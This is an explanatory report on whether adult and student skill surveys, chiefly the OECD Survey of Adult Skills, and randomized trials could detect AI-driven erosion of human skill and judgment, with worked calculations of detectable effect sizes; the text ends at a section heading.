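# Which existing statistics could detect AI-driven erosion of human skill and judgment

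## What counts as losing a skill, and what a statistic must do to show it

Deskilling is the loss of a skill that a person once had, usually because a machine has taken over the work that kept the skill in use. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, traces concern about it to the factory machinery of the late nineteenth century. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the concern has spread to writing, programming, medical diagnosis and other mental work. *Is AI ruining our skills?*, in Scientific American, reports a survey of US health-care workers, published in June 2026, in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians said they worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. Their worry doesn't show that skills have been lost. Governments and professional bodies already test adults and schoolchildren, describe occupations, count errors and score forecasts, and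 any of the resulting statistics might in principle show a loss. Whether one could in practice depends partly on the kind of loss.

"Deskilling" also has an older meaning, a reduction in the skill that a task requires, which causes some confusion. *Deskilling dilemma* (El Tarhouny and Farghaly, 2026) defines the word this way but also uses it for the erosion of doctors' own reasoning. A task can require less skill without the worker losing any. For example, a checkout with a barcode scanner requires less arithmetic than an old cash register, even if the cashier can still add. The worry about AI concerns what people can do, but statistics about occupations mostly describe what jobs require.

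### Skill with and without the machine

A taxi driver who has worked in one city for twenty years buys a satellite navigation device. She now reaches unfamiliar addresses faster, but after a few years she may navigate worse without the device than she did before she bought it. In that case, her assisted performance (how well she does the task with the machine's help) has risen while her unaided skill (how well she does it alone) has fallen, and a record of her arrival times would show only the improvement.

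Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher in Helsinki, described a similar case in 2018. A group of accountants had used an automated accounting system, without AI, for more than a decade. When they lost the system, Scientific American reports, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The quality of the accounts they produced with the system could not have shown this. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) argues that the effort that makes a task slow and unpleasant is often what fixes it in memory, so good work done with help is a poor guide to what the person has learned from it. Field evidence on AI specifically is still limited. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes people working with AI as often more capable, and the claim that they become less capable alone as contested.

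A young driver who has used navigation since her first lesson hasn't lost the skill of finding her way, because she never learned it. Medical writers call this never-skilling, as distinct from deskilling, the loss of a skill someone once had. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, trace both problems to missing practice, since people need practice both to build a skill and to keep it. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, treats deskilling as the most visible kind of failure, because the person has an earlier score that proved competence. Someone who never learned the skill has no such score, so statistics can show the failure only as a gap between today's beginners and earlier beginners at the same stage.

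Cash and colleagues also separate skills, such as arithmetic or flying, from basic abilities, such as working memory and attention. They suspect that basic abilities are harder to erode, because in decades of research on cognitive training, practice has improved the practiced task and little else. They leave open what many years of reliance on AI, or reliance in early childhood, would do. If they are right, losses will appear in the skills that people hand over to AI, and scores on a test of general mental ability could stay flat.

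Judgment means knowing when an answer is wrong, whether one's own or a machine's. The taxi driver uses judgment when she notices that the device is directing her to a village with the right name in the wrong county. Part of judgment is calibration, the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. Greengrass worries that doctors may hand judgment over to AI too, and stop asking whether its output is sound and fits their patient.

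People can also keep a skill but fail to use it. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, review research on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice and to miss whatever it fails to flag. Both experts and novices show this bias, and neither training nor instructions have prevented it. An exam without AI would give a full score to a reviewer who can find errors unaided but accepts them when a machine has approved the work. To detect this, examiners would have to leave the AI on and plant mistakes in its output.

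### When a loss matters

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, in *Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?*, an essay for The Atlantic, calls the worry about deskilling "far from fanciful" but regards some loss of skill as a normal consequence of progress. He notes that writing dulled memory but made new kinds of analysis possible, and that calculators damaged mental arithmetic but let more people do mathematics. The Week's *‘Deskilling’* quotes those lines and the essay's view that an AI tool that helps doctors find more cancers is plainly worth having even if each doctor becomes slightly less sharp without it. On this view, assisted performance is what counts, and a fall in unaided skill is not alarming by itself.

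The calculator is a disputed precedent for AI. According to *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), the fears of the 1960s proved unfounded because schools preserved the core skills and shifted their emphasis toward higher-order reasoning. The writer Adam Kotsko, in *Spare Capacity*, thinks the fears were right. He says that mental arithmetic did decline, and with it the sense of what "sounds right", so that someone who mistypes a figure accepts whatever comes out. This is his impression, and he offers no data. Still, his example suggests that calculators were safe because enough people kept enough arithmetic to notice an absurd result. AI needs that kind of checking more than a calculator does because it makes errors of its own, and it is also used for interpretation and judgment, which calculators never were.

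Contrary to the harmless-loss argument, an unaided skill keeps its value wherever people must check AI's work, do the work without AI, or learn something that builds on the skill. The law requires some of this checking. The European Union's AI Act requires organizations that deploy high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence but, as Gan and Gan observe, does not specify how those people are to keep their competence once AI does the routine work.

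Their own model shows why an organization might let a skill decline. In it, an organization uses both people and an automated checker to find errors, and the checker sometimes fails. The better the checker, the fewer extra errors human skill catches while it is running, so the organization gets less return from practice and pays for less of it. In their numerical illustration, an organization with the least informative checker detects 86.8% of errors in normal operation and 75.0% at the moment the checker fails. With the most informative checker, those figures are 99.3% and 21.5%. The figures come from assumptions, not a real workplace, and in the model most of the gap closes within ten periods as people retrain. But the model does show that a large hidden loss can happen without carelessness, since its managers foresee the decline and accept it because it is cheaper.

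People can end up working without AI for ordinary reasons, as when a doctor used to a detection tool moves to a hospital that does not have it. It is harder to see how later learning depends on earlier skill, but there is a hint of this in a trial at the AI company Anthropic. Engineers who did a coding task with an AI assistant scored lower on a quiz afterward than those who worked without one. They did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code, a skill they would need to check an assistant's work.

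Not every loss of skill is important. *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026), a philosophy paper, proposes that people should avoid deskilling only in what it calls fundamental skills. It accepts the robot vacuum cleaner and the pocket calculator but objects to a student having a language model write a first academic essay. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, gave Communications of the ACM some candidates for fundamental skills: verifying a calculation, writing clearly and analyzing information. A fall in adult literacy or numeracy would therefore deserve more attention than a fall in the speed of long division.

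### Five questions to put to any statistic

The average numeracy score of 25-year-olds could fall between two editions of a survey for several reasons. They may have forgotten what they once knew (deskilling), never learned it, or absorbed mistaken methods from faulty AI output, which Greengrass calls mis-skilling. They may also have tried less hard, or the later sample may contain more people who grew up speaking another language. The score alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. Retesting the same people would reveal deskilling, and comparing successive groups at the same age would help to reveal failure to learn, but most large surveys draw a fresh sample each time and so cannot follow individuals. The best-known study of AI and doctors' skills, on colonoscopy, has met the same objection because it did not evaluate whether individual doctors had lost skill over time.

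Five questions help to establish how much a given statistic could show:

1. Did people do the task without AI?
2. How often do results come out, and how long after the testing?
3. How small a change could the statistic register?
4. Did anyone record how much each person uses AI, and for what?
5. Is there a comparable figure from before late 2022?

A statistic that fails on the first point measures assisted performance rather than unaided skill, however precise it is. Timing matters because of lag, the time between a change in skill and the publication of a figure that could show it. If a test takes place every three years and its results appear a year later, a loss that begins just after one round can stay out of the published figures for four years.

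The smallest change a survey can detect depends on the standard deviation and the standard error. The standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another. In the Survey of Adult Skills, an international test run by the OECD, it is about 50 points in many countries, so roughly two-thirds of adults score within 50 points of their country's average. In PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, it is about 100. The standard error measures how uncertain an estimate is, such as a national average calculated from a sample. For a simple random sample, it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people tested. With 5,000 adults and a standard deviation of 50, that gives 50 ÷ √5,000, or about 0.7 points.

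A trend compares two such averages, so its standard error is √(0.7² + 0.7²), or about 1 point. The smallest detectable change is the true change that would give a statistically significant result 80% of the time. It is about 2.8 times that standard error, the sum of 1.96 for the usual 5% significance threshold and 0.84 for the 80% detection rate. In this example, that is a fall of about 2.8 points, or a little over a twentieth of a standard deviation. Real surveys can reliably detect only larger changes, because they usually sample people in clusters and because successive editions of a test are never quite identical.

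Even a clear fall in skill may have nothing to do with AI. Many other causes, called confounds, have affected the same figures since 2020, above all school closures during the pandemic. The usual way to deal with confounds is to compare groups. If skills fall further among people who use AI heavily than among similar people who hardly use it, the pandemic is a less convincing explanation, because it affected both groups. That comparison requires a record of exposure, which is how much a person or group uses AI and for what purpose.

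A yes-or-no question about AI use is a poor measure of exposure because it doesn't capture how much people use AI. In mid-2023, 21% of US employees used AI at work and 4% used it daily, according to Gallup polling reported in The Decoder's *Nearly half of US workers now use AI on the job*. By August 2026, the shares were 53% and 16%, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but the overall shares include people who use AI only a few times a year. In a separate national tracker, reported by Nordqvist (2026) in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, 45.2% of employed adults used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026, but that use took up only 6.3% of all working hours. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, also found that the 9% of US workers who say AI saves them eight or more hours a week account for more than half of all the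 hours saved.

What people use AI for matters at least as much as how many hours they use it. Cash and colleagues describe an experiment in which high school students practiced mathematics with one of two AI tools. When the students later worked without AI, those whose tool would solve problems for them did worse than students who had never had AI, while those whose tool tutored them by probing what they knew did no worse. A survey that recorded only whether students used AI for mathematics would not distinguish the two groups.

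The date in the last question is when ChatGPT was released, and few people had a general-purpose AI assistant before then. For older and more specialized automation, such as autopilots, the baseline has to come before that particular tool. An early baseline has a drawback, though, because a comparison that starts in 2018 covers the whole pandemic as well as the spread of AI. One that starts in spring 2022 leaves out the first two years of disruption, but few large tests ran between then and ChatGPT's release.

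## How big a loss experiments suggest, and how it shrinks in a national average

Randomized trials give the best idea of how large a loss a statistic would have to detect. Researchers randomly choose who may use AI on a task, then test everyone without it. To compare trials that use different tests, they divide the gap between the groups' average scores by the standard deviation (SD) of the scores. A loss of 0.2 SD would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd.

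### Trials in which people did worse after using AI

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment on mathematics practice that Cash and colleagues describe, which took place at a Turkish high school in the fall of 2023. Some classes practiced with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, some with a version that gave hints but withheld answers, and some with only their books and notes. Each session ended with a closed-book exam on similar problems. Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the book-only group in practice and 17% lower on the exam. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the drop in exam scores as 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the book-only group's standard deviation (SD) as 0.277, so the loss was about 0.2 SD. Students with the hint-giving version scored about the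 same on the exam as the book-only group.

The researchers concluded that the main cause of the loss was students asking the ordinary chatbot for solutions instead of working them out. The students' most common message was "What is the answer?" The chatbot's mistakes might also have misled them, since it solved only about half of the practice problems correctly.

Adults can also do worse after a few minutes with AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three short online experiments with Americans. In the first, people solved 12 fraction problems with or without an AI assistant, then three more without AI. Those who had used AI did 0.45 SD worse on the last three. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants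 could pass this check by copying AI's answers. The second experiment repeated the first with an unaided pretest, and the gap was 0.20 SD. In the third, on reading comprehension, it was 0.42 SD.

Much of the gap may come from practice that the AI group missed, since people are unlikely to forget how to subtract fractions in ten minutes. The comparison group had just worked through 11 problems and seen the right answer after each mistake, while 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. Some of the gap may also come from differences in effort, because pay did not depend on the score, and people who had used AI skipped more of the final problems in the first and third experiments. In the repeat of the fractions experiment, the difference in skipping was too small to distinguish from chance.

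The largest loss comes from the trial at Anthropic. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a code library that none of them had used before. On a quiz immediately afterward, those who had worked with an AI assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (0.74 SD) than those who had not. More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, but the quiz covered only the new library. The trial is therefore evidence of failure to acquire a skill, but it did not test whether experienced programmers lose skills they already have.

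Programmers who left the coding or debugging to the assistant averaged below 40% on the quiz. Those who asked it for explanations, or only about concepts, averaged 65% or more. Each group had two to seven members, who chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so the stronger programmers may have asked better questions. A logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has the same problem. People requested more AI help when it was cheaper, and those who requested it did worse once it was gone, but people who struggle with puzzles are also more likely to ask for help.

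### Trials in which people did better

Other trials have found the opposite. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students allowed to use ChatGPT scored 0.28 SD higher on an unaided test immediately afterward. Some of them broke the test rules, which the researchers estimate explains about a fifth of the gain. A week later, when nobody broke the rules, the ChatGPT group was still 0.21 SD ahead, although a gap that size could arise by chance about 7% of the time. These students had spent less of their time writing and more reading and searching for information.

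Both groups in this trial studied for about the same time, so the trial does not measure any learning that students outside a laboratory may lose by using AI to finish early and do something else. Contractor and Reyes also found an average gain of 0.19 SD (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29) when they pooled 14 other studies. However, many trials in this field use specially designed tutors, which may teach better than the chatbots most students use.

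The most relevant trial for experienced adults involved 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms. Its registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, describes drafting and critique tasks with and without AI, repeated after three months and scored by raters who did not know which group a lawyer was in. According to The Signal, a newsletter, lawyers who had used AI for the three months did 0.32 SD better than the others on the final test without it. Senior lawyers gained 0.45 SD. Junior lawyers had more good results and more poor ones, and Contractor and Reyes summarize the trial as showing no improvement for juniors. The researchers suggest that people may need a foundation of expertise before AI can teach them anything lasting. In another trial, which the law professor Daniel Schwarcz discusses in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, law students who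 used AI early in a series of tasks did better later without it.

Teaching people how to use AI can matter more than giving them access to it. *Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) reports two trials with econometrics students in Chile, all of whom could use a chatbot built for their course. Messages encouraging students to use the chatbot had no detectable effect on their midterm results, but messages showing them how to use it as a tutor raised final exam scores by 0.21 standard deviations.

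The longest trial found a small gain. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, followed students in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Some practiced mathematics on the Khan Academy website with an AI tutor that coached them instead of giving answers. They gained 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, about what earlier research found for Khan Academy without AI. But the median student messaged the tutor on only a third of practice days, so the trial provides little evidence about heavy use. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), which tests feedback meant to stop people handing their thinking to AI, similarly notes that restricted assistants in earlier work have prevented losses but not yet produced gains over no AI.

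| Trial | People | Time with AI | Unaided test | Effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, ordinary chatbot | Nearly 1,000 students in all groups | Practice in four 90-minute sessions | Same session | −0.20 |
| Bastani and colleagues, hints only | As above | As above | Same session | −0.01 |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions with pretest | 585 adults | Under 15 minutes | Immediately | −0.20 |
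| Liu and colleagues, reading | 168 adults | Under 13 minutes | Immediately | −0.42 |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers | Up to 35 minutes | Immediately | −0.74 |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 undergraduates | Up to 35 minutes | Immediately; a week later | +0.28; +0.21 |
| Patent lawyers, as reported by The Signal | 133 lawyers | Three months | After three months | +0.32 |
| Gallegos, AI with guidance against AI without | 289 undergraduates | Weeks before an exam | Final exam | +0.21 |
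| Oreopoulos and Low | Students in 18 schools | Two school years | During the two years | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |

People tend to learn less when AI does the work for them, and they can learn more when it explains things. The national effect therefore depends on how many people use it in each way, which a trial can't measure. These trials also don't show what happens to a skill after years of disuse. Most lasted between a few minutes and a few weeks, and several tested people immediately afterward. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the losses they measured would last even a few hours, though they cite a 2025 trial by André Barcaui in which undergraduates showed lasting losses after doing coursework with AI. Only the patent-lawyer trial tested experienced professionals on work they already did, and it found a gain. The colonoscopy study, which suggests a loss among experienced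 doctors, was not randomized.

A loss of 0.2 SD is a reasonable figure for working out what a survey could detect, since both the Turkish trial and the better-designed fractions experiment found a loss of that size. It is not a forecast, because years of reliance could produce a much larger loss, or none.

### From individual losses to a national average

Suppose that 1,000 adults take a test with a standard deviation of 50 points. AI has cost 300 of them 0.2 SD each, which is 10 points, and has not changed the scores of the other 700. Together the 300 have lost 3,000 points, so the average for all 1,000 has fallen by 3 points. In general:

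**change in the average = share of people affected × average effect on each of them**

If 30% of people lose an average of 0.2 SD and the rest lose nothing, the national average falls by 30% × 0.2 SD = 0.06 SD, or about 3 points in the Survey of Adult Skills and 6 in PISA. An effect shrinks this way whenever the average includes unaffected people, which is called dilution.

The average would fall by the same 3 points if 6% of adults lost a full standard deviation, a far more serious loss for each of them, so the average can't distinguish the two cases. Gains elsewhere can also offset losses. If another 20% of adults learned more with AI and gained 0.2 SD, the average would fall by only 0.02 SD, or 1 point in the adult survey, although AI had changed the skills of half the population.

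A broad test dilutes the effect further. Bastani and colleagues tested students on the topics they had just practiced, and their four sessions covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics. If the loss were confined to those topics, and an exam on the whole semester had the same spread of scores, 0.2 SD would shrink to roughly 0.03 SD even among the students who had used the chatbot. A national survey of numeracy covers a wider range of skills than a semester of mathematics, so people could lose the ability to do one kind of task with little effect on their overall score.

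If years of reliance on AI caused a larger loss, such as 0.5 SD in 30% of adults, the average in the adult survey would fall by 7.5 points.

### How small a change a survey can detect

Whether a survey would detect a 3-point fall depends on its smallest detectable change, which is 2.8 standard errors. If a country ran the same two rounds of the survey many times, with fresh samples each time, the estimated changes would form a bell curve around the true change. The standard error is the standard deviation of that curve.

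If the true fall were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the threshold for significance, half of the estimates would fall short of it and the survey would miss a real decline half the time. In a bell curve, 80% of the values lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below the center, so the survey will detect the decline 80% of the time only if the true fall exceeds the threshold by 0.84 standard errors:

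**smallest detectable change = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error of the change = 2.8 × standard error of the change**

In the earlier example of two random samples of 5,000 adults, the standard error of the change was 1 point and the smallest detectable change was 2.8 points, so a 3-point fall would be just large enough to detect.

Real surveys have a further source of error. Successive editions of a test use partly different questions, and one edition may be slightly harder in a way that the scoring does not fully correct. The resulting uncertainty is the linking error, and it enters the formula alongside the standard errors of the two averages:

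**standard error of the change = √(first standard error² + second standard error² + linking error²)**

With a linking error of 2 points, the standard error in the example rises from 1 point to √(1 + 4), or about 2.2, and the smallest detectable change rises to just over 6 points. Even testing every adult in the country would reduce that change only to 5.6 points, because a larger sample does not reduce the linking error.

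Dividing the smallest change a survey can reliably detect by the share of people affected gives the loss each of them would need to have for the survey to detect it. If the survey can detect a 6.3-point change and 30% of adults are affected, each would have to lose 21 points, or 0.42 SD, about twice the loss in the Turkish trial. If only 10% are affected, each would have to lose 63 points, more than one standard deviation. The 3-point fall in the national average would be statistically significant only about one time in four, so a report of "no significant change" would be weak evidence that nobody had lost any skill.

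The programming trial is a poor guide to the size of the loss because it was so small. With 26 people in each group, the same calculation gives a standard error of √(1/26 + 1/26), or about 0.28 SD, for the difference, so the trial could reliably detect only a loss of about 0.78 SD or more. When a small trial does find a significant effect, the estimate tends to be too high, because a lower estimate would not have been significant. Reliably detecting a loss of 0.2 SD takes about 390 people in each group. The second fractions experiment came fairly close, with 308 people in one group and 277 in the other.

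### Comparing people who use AI more and less

Difference in differences puts a number on the comparison between heavy and light users of AI. Researchers take the change in the more exposed group and subtract the change in the less exposed one. The following scores are invented:

| Group | Average before AI | Average after AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| More exposed | 280 | 272 | −8 |
| Less exposed | 262 | 259 | −3 |
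| Difference in differences | | | −5 |

Suppose disrupted schooling lowered both groups' average scores by 2 points. AI then lowered scores by 10 points for 60% of the more exposed group and 10% of the less exposed group, which reduced the averages by another 6 points and 1 point. Subtracting the less exposed group's decline from the more exposed group's removes the effect of schooling. But it also removes the 1 point that the less exposed group lost to AI, so the result is 5 points when AI actually lowered the more exposed group's average by 6. This underestimate will grow as AI spreads, because fewer people will have low exposure.

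The method assumes that without AI, both groups would have changed by the same amount. They need not start at the same level, and in the table they don't. Researchers can't test this assumption directly, but with at least two rounds from before AI, they can check whether the groups changed by similar amounts then. Even if they did, a later event could affect the groups differently. If the pandemic had caused a 5-point loss in the more exposed group and none in the other, researchers using this method would wrongly attribute that loss to AI.

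The mix of people in each group also has to stay similar over time. If employers who adopt AI begin to hire less skilled applicants because the software makes up for their lack of skill, average skill in exposed jobs will fall without anyone becoming less skilled.

Difference in differences is less precise than a simple trend. If each round tests 5,000 adults, half in each group, every average has a standard error of 1 point. The calculation uses four averages, so its standard error is √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1), or 2 points, and its smallest detectable change is 5.6 points. The 5-point difference in the table would be significant only about 70% of the time. But if a slightly harder edition of the test lowers both groups' scores equally, most of the linking error cancels out.

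Researchers can apply the same reasoning to tasks instead of people. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compares students' results on mathematics problems by year, by how easily AI could do the problem, and by whether anyone supervised the work. After generative AI became available, students began finishing the problems that AI could easily do more quickly, but only when unsupervised. They also remembered less of the material in later supervised tests, where AI was forbidden. A general decline in students' mathematics would not explain why unsupervised work on these problems in particular sped up. But the researchers inferred AI use from this pattern instead of observing it, so their conclusion holds only if nothing else changed how students handled the same problems.

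## The OECD Survey of Adult Skills

The Survey of Adult Skills measures how well adults read, calculate and solve problems on their own. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs it under the Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies, so researchers usually call it PIAAC. About 160,000 people aged 16 to 65, in 31 countries and economies, took part in the latest round, according to the OECD's *Do Adults Have the Skills They Need to Thrive* (2024).

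### A supervised test, usually at home

An interviewer visits the participant, usually at home, and begins with questions about education, work and background. The participant then takes a test on the interviewer's tablet while the interviewer supervises. There is no time limit. Under the rules in the OECD's *The methodology of the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills*, interviewers may fix technical problems and encourage people to keep trying, but may not help with the answers. A participant could hardly consult a chatbot unnoticed, so the scores measure unaided skill. Calculators are allowed, however, so the numeracy score might not fall if people became worse at mental arithmetic but still knew what to calculate.

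The test covers three skills, which the US National Center for Education Statistics defines in its *PIAAC Cycle 2 Methodology and Technical Notes*. Literacy is the ability to understand and evaluate written texts, including digital ones. Numeracy is the ability to use mathematical information and reason about it. Adaptive problem solving is the ability to reach a goal in a changing situation when the method isn't obvious. The adaptive problem solving test was new in 2022–23 and shares no questions with the problem-solving test it replaced, so only literacy and numeracy can be compared over time.

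Participants first answer 16 fairly easy questions. Most then take longer tests in two of the three skills, chosen at random. The software generally gives harder questions to people who are doing well. Because nobody answers every question, the OECD estimates each person's scores from their answers and background information such as their education.

The survey does not test writing or programming, which people often hand over to AI. None of its questions require specialist knowledge, so it would miss a decline in radiologists' ability to read scans. But it touches on judgment, since the 2022–23 literacy test put more emphasis than the previous one on judging whether information is accurate and relevant. After the test, participants say how hard they tried and how well they think they did. Researchers could compare how well participants think they did with their actual scores to get a rough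 measure of how accurately people judge their own performance.

### Scores were falling before AI spread

Twenty-seven countries and economies have results from both the first cycle of the survey, which ran from 2011 to 2018, and the second. The OECD's *How adults’ proficiency in key information-processing skills has changed* reports that average literacy fell significantly in 11 of them, rose in two and did not change significantly in 14. It fell most in Poland (31 points), Lithuania (28), Korea (23) and New Zealand (21), and rose in Finland (15) and Denmark (9). Numeracy did better, rising in eight and falling in seven. The declines in literacy were largely among people with the lowest scores.

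AI can explain little or none of this. For 21 of the 27 countries, the comparison begins in 2011–12. Interviews for the second cycle began on September 1, 2022, almost three months before ChatGPT appeared. Six countries finished by the end of April 2023 and the last five by August 6. Some of the later participants could have used ChatGPT for up to eight months, but Gallup's polling suggests daily use was still rare.

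The 2022–23 scores are therefore a good baseline. They also come after the worst of the pandemic, so they already reflect any damage it did to the skills of people who were then 16 or older, but not its effect on younger children. A child who was six when schools closed in 2020 will be 18 in 2032 and old enough to take the test, so a fall in young adults' scores by then could reflect missed schooling as well as AI.

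Each round tests a new sample of people, but researchers can still follow a generation across rounds. People aged 27 to 34 in 2023 were in their teens or twenties at the previous test. Their generation had gained skills since then in many countries but lost them in six, including Korea and Poland. In nearly half of the countries, older adults' literacy scores fell by more than 20 points as their generation aged. If AI causes deskilling, a generation should lose more, or gain less, than earlier generations did at the same ages. The survey can help to distinguish deskilling from failure to learn, which would lower the scores of each new group of young adults.

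### When the next scores will come

The OECD published the results on December 10, 2024, 16 months after the last interviews. The next round will test eight other countries. According to the Slovenian Institute for Adult Education, which is preparing Slovenia's part, a pilot will take place in early 2027 and the main survey in 2028, with the first data due in December 2029, seven years after ChatGPT's release.

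Even then, the new data will be of little use for measuring change since 2022. The institute names seven of the countries (Slovenia, Greece, Romania, Saudi Arabia, Rwanda, Australia and Uruguay), and none has a score from 2022–23. Australia and Greece took part in the first cycle, according to a list from NCES, but comparing new scores with those would combine changes from the years of AI with changes from most of the decade before. In that decade, scores in many other countries fell by more than AI might plausibly have lowered them since.

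The OECD's *The Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)* describes the survey as running every ten years. Judging by that interval, the 31 countries with a good baseline will probably next be surveyed in about 2032–33, though the pandemic delayed the last cycle by a year. If the results again take 16 months, they will appear in about 2034. A loss of skill that began in 2023 could therefore take 11 years to appear in the published figures.

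A country that wanted an earlier answer could test its adults between cycles, as the United States did in 2014 and 2017. This would be expensive, since even a country joining the 2028 round has to pay €600,000 toward OECD overheads, plus the full cost of its own fieldwork.

### How large a loss would have to be

The survey's linking error is 3.27 points for literacy and 2.95 for numeracy. It reflects the mix of old and new questions in each cycle, and the OECD assumes that any resulting discrepancy is the same for every country and skill level.

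Suppose that a country's average literacy score has a standard error of 1 point in each cycle. The standard error of the change is then:

**√(1² + 1² + 3.27²) = 3.56 points**

Multiplying the standard error by 2.8 gives a smallest detectable change of about 10 points. If AI affects 30% of adults, they would have to lose an average of 33 points for the survey to detect the change reliably. That is about two-thirds of a standard deviation, and more than three times the loss of about 10 points in the Turkish mathematics trial. A loss as large as the trial's would be reliably detectable only if AI had affected every adult in the country. If it had affected 30% of them, the survey would have only about a 13% chance of showing a statistically significant change. The survey can detect slightly smaller changes in numeracy, of about 9 points.

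Even if a country tested every adult in both cycles, the smallest reliably detectable change in literacy would be 9.2 points, and no change of less than 6.4 points could be statistically significant. France's fall of 6.7 points was just above the 6.4-point minimum.

Averaging many countries together doesn't help much either, because they all share the same discrepancy. If the later literacy test was in effect 3 points harder than the scoring allowed for, all 27 countries' scores are 3 points too low, so the 11 falls in literacy are not independent pieces of evidence. The differences between countries are more reliable, since no linking discrepancy can explain why Finland rose by 15 points while Korea fell by 23.

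The value for the next cycle will depend on how much the OECD changes the test again. The calculations here assume that the value will be about the same as in the last cycle.

### Comparing groups within countries

The linking error largely cancels in a comparison between two groups, so the OECD leaves it out when it calculates how the gap between men and women, or between young and old, has changed. Researchers could do the same for the gap between people who are more and less exposed to AI.

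Suppose that half of each country's sample is in each group. With half as many people, each group's average has a standard error of √2, or about 1.4 points, instead of 1. The standard error of the difference in differences is then √(2 + 2 + 2 + 2), or about 2.8 points, which is only a modest improvement on 3.56 in a single country. But the remaining error comes from sampling, which is independent in each country, so averaging across 27 countries divides it by √27, or about 5.2.

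The following table compares the literacy results. For the first two rows, the last column assumes that AI affects 30% of all adults. For the other two, it assumes that AI affects 60% of the more exposed group and 10% of the less exposed one, so the difference between the groups is half the average loss per affected person.

| Comparison | Standard error | Smallest detectable change | Loss needed per affected person |
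|---|---|---|---|
| National average, one country | 3.56 | 10.0 points | 33 points |
| National averages, 27 countries combined | 3.28 | 9.2 points | 31 points |
| More and less exposed groups, one country | 2.83 | 7.9 points | 16 points |
| More and less exposed groups, 27 countries combined | 0.54 | 1.5 points | 3 points |

A loss of 3 points is about 0.06 standard deviations, less than a third of the loss in the Turkish trial. One method could therefore detect a small effect in the same data where another could miss a very large one. The 3-point figure is optimistic because it assumes that all 27 countries will take part again and that researchers can sort people into groups this distinct.

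The survey has not recorded who uses AI, so researchers cannot use it to compare users with non-users. The OECD revised the 2023 questionnaire partly to reflect a decade of technological change, but did so before ChatGPT was released. It is unclear whether the 2028 questionnaire will ask about AI. The Slovenian Institute for Adult Education mentions no such question in its account of the preparations. Countries might be able to add one, since the 2022–23 rules let each country include up to five minutes of its own questions.

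The survey draws a new sample each cycle, so a question about AI in the next cycle would not show which of the people tested in 2022–23 went on to use it heavily. Researchers therefore need groups they can identify in both cycles. Occupation is an obvious choice because the questionnaire records it in detail. Answers about AI use in the later cycle would show which occupations rely on it most, and researchers could then compare how scores in those occupations had changed. This approach would leave out people who have never worked, reduce the sample, and miss people who use AI mainly outside work.

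The groups were also already diverging before AI. Literacy declined more among people with little education than among the highly educated, and the gap widened in most countries. If AI use is concentrated in occupations that employ graduates and this trend continues, the more exposed group would appear to do relatively well, which could hide a loss caused by AI. Researchers could allow for this by testing whether the gap changed differently after 2023 than before. That calculation needs three cycles instead of two and is less precise: in the 27-country example, the smallest detectable change rises from 1.5 to about 2.6 points, still far below 10. It also assumes that the old trend would have continued at the same pace without AI.

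### Ageing, migration and the switch to tablets

A country's average can fall even if nobody's skills decline. Older people and immigrants tend to score lower on the test, and both groups have grown in most participating countries. To measure this effect, the OECD reweighted the 2022–23 samples to match the earlier mix of ages, sexes and immigrant backgrounds. The adjustment reduced Austria's fall in literacy from 11.9 points to 5.6 and France's from 6.7 to 5.0, and neither remaining fall was statistically significant. In Norway and Sweden, where literacy had appeared stable, the adjusted scores rose.

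In most countries the adjustment made only a modest difference, so these demographic changes do not explain the general pattern. But even a modest difference matters when the effect being measured is small. The adjustment moved Austria's result by about 6 points. If AI lowered the scores of 30% of adults by 0.2 standard deviations each, the average would fall by only about 3 points. Researchers can make the same correction next time, but only for characteristics that the survey records.

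The test format also changed. In the first cycle, the standard version ran on a laptop and about a quarter of participants worked on paper, while in the second cycle everyone used a tablet. The OECD's field trial supported the comparability of the formats, although NCES still advises caution in comparing the cycles. Comparing groups would cancel out the effect of tablets if they made the test slightly harder for everyone, but not if they made it harder mainly for people who rarely use such devices. The newer questions, more of which involve interactive material, could create the same problem. Heavy AI users may be more comfortable with screens than other people, so a more digital test could raise their relative scores even if their reading had not improved.

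### Falling response rates

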